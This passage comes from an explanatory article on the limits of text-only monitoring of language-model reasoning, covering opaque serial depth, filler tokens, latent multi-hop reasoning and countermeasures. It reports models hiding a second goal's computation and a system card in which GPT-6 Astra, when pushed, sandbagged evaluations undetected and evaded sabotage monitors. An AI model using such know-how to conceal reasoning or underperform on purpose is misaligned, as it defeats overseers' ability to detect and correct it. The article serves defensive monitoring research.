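Anthropic's system works in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, including any justified refusals. In about 198,000 attempts to get around the system, testers found one attack that produced detailed answers to most of their target questions.

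## Judging what a monitor that reads only text can miss

Probes need access to a model's activations, but many monitors, whether people or other language models, can read only the prompt, any written reasoning and the reply. How much they can miss depends on how much the model can work out between one written token and the next.

### The limit on hidden steps

Like the template tokens, 300 dots after a question don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent layers, which stays at 32 in the smallest Llama 3 model. If the model instead writes 500 tokens of reasoning, the chain can run through up to 16,000 layers, and it passes through a readable token after every 32 layers.

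A standard transformer can send information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing a token, so a model must write out some of its reasoning when a task has enough sequential steps. Korbak and colleagues based their 2025 case for monitoring chains of thought partly on this property. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns the argument into a measurement. It treats a model's computation as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable token, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can search all such circuits, but any one of them gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B at its maximum context length, the bound is 11,662 operations, and only 340 of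 these come from the length of the text.

Length matters so little because a computer can add *n* numbers in pairs, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different operations and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, a residual stream of *d* numbers and *S* tokens:

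$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

The river question and its template are 20 tokens in Llama 3, which gives 32 × (48 + 5 + 17) = 2,240 operations. Adding 300 dots raises the total by 6%, to 2,368.

The limit is useful to a monitor only if the written tokens are readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text and nobody has since changed the model to treat it as another kind of data. This standard is generous, since it includes text that has become garbled during reinforcement learning, but it excludes the abstract tokens in *Thinking Without Words*, which replace written reasoning and use up to 11.6 times fewer tokens. The model chooses each abstract token and then reads it back, unlike the dots in a fixed row, so each abstract token adds a pass through the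 layers but nothing a person can read.

Other designs allow much longer hidden chains.

| Design | What limits the hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with readable tokens | One pass through the layers |
| Looped transformer, which reuses its layers | Layers in the loop times the number of loops |
| Recurrent blocks, whose state at each token builds on the previous one | Layers plus number of tokens |
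| Latent reasoning, which feeds hidden states back in | One pass times the number of latent steps |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | No fixed limit |

In the third design, dots could add sequential steps as well as parallel ones.

This became a public dispute in September 2026, after The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers. Fortune (2026) described the alarm among safety researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, although a model that does more in each pass may need to write less. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two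 or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

The length of the hidden chain also depends on the design of the KV cache. If the early loops at one token can read what the late loops stored at previous tokens, the chain can grow with every token, even when there are only a few loops per token.

### What padding can and can't compute

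A transformer can do a lot of computation in parallel within a limited depth. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out exactly which yes-or-no problems a transformer can solve with a fixed number of layers when the number of blank tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length *n*. Their transformer has a causal mask, a start token and no position embeddings, and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of *n*. Each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring tokens and averages them if there is a tie. The model can also select parts of the residual stream before each normalisation.

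The problems these models can solve are exactly those in a class called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where each gate can take any number of inputs. The circuits must also be uniform, which means that one simple rule describes the circuit for every input length. If the model may repeat a block of layers about log<sup>*d*</sup> *n* times, it can solve exactly the problems in TC<sup>*d*</sup>, whose circuits may be correspondingly deeper:

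$$\mathsf{AHAT}^0_* = \text{FO-uniform } \mathsf{TC}^0, \qquad \mathsf{AHAT}^d_* = \text{L-uniform } \mathsf{TC}^d \quad (d \ge 1)$$

AHAT stands for the type of transformer, the superscript gives the amount of looping, and the star means any polynomial amount of padding. FO and L are two versions of the uniformity condition.

The proof uses the fact that every problem in TC⁰ can be written as a logical statement about positions in the input, such as "there are positions *i*, *j* and *k* whose numbers add up to zero". With three variables and an input of length 12, there are 12³ = 1,728 ways to choose the positions, and the construction gives each choice its own blank token. Each layer then evaluates one part of the statement for all choices at once. A causal mask increases the number of tokens by a factor that depends on the number of layers. This general method uses more tokens than 3SUM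 requires, since the method described earlier needs only one dot for each of the 66 pairs.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) studies transformers with softmax attention, a fixed number of layers and a residual stream whose width grows with log *n*. With a polynomial number of pause tokens and constant numerical precision, these models solve exactly the problems in AC⁰, which is like TC⁰ but without majority gates. With logarithmic precision, they solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. In the proof, each pause token simulates a gate or a wire in a circuit. The position embeddings determine which one, so they have to encode the circuit, and a deployed chat model's position embeddings don't do that.

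| Transformer with polynomial padding | Class | A task it can solve | A task it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, constant precision | AC⁰ | 3SUM with numbers of fixed length | Parity: whether the number of 1s is odd (proved) |
| Fixed depth, logarithmic precision | TC⁰ | Parity | Connectivity: whether a path joins two nodes of a directed graph (widely believed) |
| Layers looped about log *n* times, logarithmic precision | TC¹ | Connectivity | Working out the output of any given logic circuit (widely believed) |

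A transformer that writes polynomially many reasoning tokens can do the last task too.

The word "strictly" in London and Kanade's title applies to constant precision, where they prove that pause tokens let models solve problems they couldn't otherwise solve, provided each input length may have its own parameters. If a simple procedure has to generate all the parameters, their proof needs more than a polynomial number of pause tokens and covers only models with the same fixed number of layers. At logarithmic precision, they couldn't prove that pause tokens add anything. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the classes of problems that padded transformers can solve depend on depth and numerical precision but barely on the type of attention or the width of the model, so the idealised attention in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof is not a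 serious weakness.

The theorems apply as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out a model solving any particular small problem. To test connectivity, a model can first find all pairs of nodes that an edge joins, then repeatedly combine paths, doubling their maximum length each time. A graph with 16 nodes needs four doublings and 16³ = 4,096 combinations of a start, a middle and an end node. A model with dozens of layers might have enough depth for this. A graph with 1,000 nodes needs only ten doublings but a billion combinations, so the main limit would be room for the combinations, not the number of layers.

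The theorems also don't show that a model will learn to use the padding. London and Kanade trained a two-layer transformer on parity for sequences of up to 300 bits. Its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits without pause tokens. The model did much better with as many pause tokens as bits, but only because it was also trained on what to compute at each pause token. None of their models beat chance at any length when trained on the final answer alone.

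London and Kanade conclude that the risk of models using pause tokens for deceptive reasoning is limited, because pause tokens help with fewer problems than written reasoning does and ordinary training data rarely shows parallel computation. The first reason still holds for standard transformers, but the second is now weaker because several newer models benefit from filler without special training.

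### What is left when the reasoning is deleted

The state at any token of a standard transformer depends only on the weights and on the tokens up to that point. At layer *l* and position *i*,

$$h_i^{(l)} = F_l(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_i)$$

where *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>i</sub> are the tokens and *F*<sub>l</sub> is a fixed function. Randomness enters only when the software samples the next token, and the result then becomes part of the sequence. An end-of-turn marker can't store a secret that the earlier tokens don't determine. An auditor who has the weights and the exact token IDs can recompute its state later, apart from small rounding differences.

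Chat templates that delete old reasoning, as Qwen3's does, can also remove information that later tokens stored from it. Suppose a user asks whether 8,633 is prime. The model writes a long chain of thought, finds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, and replies "No". The word "No" and the end-of-turn marker can attend to the reasoning, so their keys and values may contain the factors. When the user then asks what the factors are, the template removes the chain of thought, and the server rebuilds the cache from the remaining text. The end-of-turn marker's new state is computed from the question and the word "No", without the reasoning, so the model has to find the factors again.

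If the server removes the cache entries for the reasoning but keeps those for the reply, the remaining entries may still contain the factors. An auditor therefore needs to know how the server handles the cache as well as what the template deletes. The reply's wording can also carry information about the reasoning, since it depends on it, but that information is in the text even if a reader doesn't notice it.

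Rebuilding the cache limits what a model can hide over a long conversation. Any result that took several written steps to reach has to appear in the remaining text or the model loses it. Sheffield and colleagues similarly argue that replacing an agent's full context with a written summary adds no opaque depth. But deleting old reasoning makes no difference if the model can work out the same conclusion from the same context in a single pass every time.

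### How much models work out without writing

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions that combine several facts and must be answered immediately. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state that joined the union nth, where n is the atomic number of selenium. The model has to get from selenium to 34, from 34 to Kansas, and from Kansas to its motto. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300.

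| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, so Opus 4's three-hop results are barely above guessing. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three in its best condition, so most of the ability to answer multi-hop questions is new.

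Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt prefilled the answer and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the software returning that text, which would inflate its scores.

If Gemini is a standard transformer, it must already have had enough layers for three hops, and the filler only made success more likely. The number of hops a model can manage without writing out the steps also depends on how easily it can find each fact. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 lookup tables with all the necessary facts and repeated the problem, it answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly.

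Whether a model can combine facts without writing out its reasoning also depends on how it learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts this way, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the two was real. A test that uses only invented facts could therefore underestimate what a model can do with its ordinary knowledge.

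These questions give the model only one goal. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler helps a model meet a second goal at the same time. The system prompt told the model to multiply two four-digit numbers but to answer "N/A" if the product *x* met a certain condition. The table shows how often the models answered "N/A" when they should have.

| Condition | Opus 4.5, no filler | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
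|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* is odd | 33.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| *x* leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 8.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| 4*x* leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For Opus 4.5, only the first gain is statistically significant, and the model can check that condition without computing the product. A product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, so the model only has to look at the last digit of each. The table counts only the problems where "N/A" was right, so a model could score higher by giving that answer more often. Opus 4.5's accuracy on the other problems didn't change, which makes this less likely. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell substantially, and Baherwani and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for the condition and got worse at the multiplication as a result.

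Only the calculation is "hidden" here. A text monitor that reads the system prompt can see the rule and check whether each answer follows it, but it can't see how the model checked the condition. Baherwani and colleagues say the experiment demonstrates a capability and doesn't show a model evading a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour. Greenblatt's questions also demonstrate a capability rather than evasion, because the model had no reason to conceal anything.

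Baherwani and colleagues also looked for hidden work in meaningful text. They gave Qwen3-235B two maths problems at once and used reinforcement learning to encourage it to work on the second problem while writing out its reasoning for the first. The model found other ways to get the reward. In one version, accuracy on the second problem was 96.5%. It fell to 94.4% when they deleted the first piece of reasoning, and recovered fully when they put a single random token in its place, so the model didn't need any particular text in that position. The experiment used only one model, and the problems were easy enough that it may have had little need to hide any work.

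### The debate over written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues argue that readable reasoning is valuable but fragile, and that developers should try to preserve it. Emmons and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Brauer and colleagues, argue more narrowly that when a task is too hard for a model to do without a chain of thought, the model struggles to evade monitors unless it gets significant help. For such tasks, a monitor can work if the text reveals enough to catch the behaviour it is looking for, even if the text isn't a faithful account of everything the model computed.

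The results on filler are consistent with this argument but limit where it applies. A model that can answer a three-hop question immediately doesn't have to write anything about the intermediate steps. The argument therefore covers only harmful behaviour that takes more steps than the model can manage in one pass. A plan to break into a computer network over several days almost certainly takes that many, but choosing a wrong answer on purpose may not, since the model needs little more than the right answer and a reason to avoid it.

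OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results that fit this distinction. Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes get past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and takes this to indicate that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that require less reasoning. These tests mainly measure what Astra can do when told to, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't attribute the evasion to filler or template tokens, and a model can also evade a monitor by leaving information out of its written reasoning.

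Brauer and colleagues succeeded in decoding the dots, and they conclude that monitorability is a property of the whole computation and not just of the text. This is a good answer to the claim that unwritten reasoning can't be overseen, at least for a developer with access to the weights, but they didn't test the decoding on goals or intentions.

Baherwani and colleagues expect unwritten reasoning to become more common. They point out that a server can process a fixed sequence of filler in parallel but must generate written reasoning one token at a time, which gives developers a financial incentive to move reasoning out of the text. That incentive is weak as long as filler helps much less than written reasoning does.

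### Responses by cost and coverage

A developer who relies on a text monitor can start by measuring what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. If the model performs at chance on a task when it must answer immediately, both with and without filler tokens, then it should need to write some reasoning to succeed. If it does well, it may solve the task without writing any reasoning for the monitor to check. The developer has to repeat the test for each new model, since newer models can often do more without written reasoning.

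Such tests need many examples. Detecting a change from 33.5% to 44.5% with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, takes about 310 problems in each condition. Detecting a change from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200. Using the same problems in both conditions usually reduces these numbers, but a null result on a hundred problems is still almost no evidence against effects of this size.

| Response | What it covers | Cost | What it misses |
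|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate opaque depth | The longest hidden chain the design allows, even before training | Very low for a developer who knows the architecture | What the model does within that depth |
| Test the model without written steps | Tasks it can do without leaving reasoning in the text | Hundreds or thousands of short runs per task | Tasks outside the test set |
| Remove contentless output | Computation at filler that the model itself writes | Low, with a possible loss of accuracy | Template tokens and ordinary words |
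| Compare answers with and without filler | Whether the filler changes behaviour | About twice the computation for each prompt tested | What the model computed, and why the answer changed |
| Read the activations | Every token, including the template | Access to the weights, extra computation and validation | Anything the probe or decoder can't recognise |

To remove contentless output such as a row of dots, the server has to cut it from the sequence, rebuild the cache from that point and have the model generate its answer again. Deleting the dots only from the displayed reply isn't enough. The template can't be removed this way, because the model relies on it to recognise the turns.

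The comparison test is the only one in the table that outsiders can run on individual answers from a closed model, and then only if the service lets them control the filler. It can produce false alarms, because filler can change an answer for reasons other than added computation. A developer can follow up a suspicious difference by reading the activations for those few prompts. The developer doesn't have to store activations for all its traffic, because it can recompute them if it keeps the exact token IDs, including any reasoning that the template later deletes, and the version of the model that processed them.
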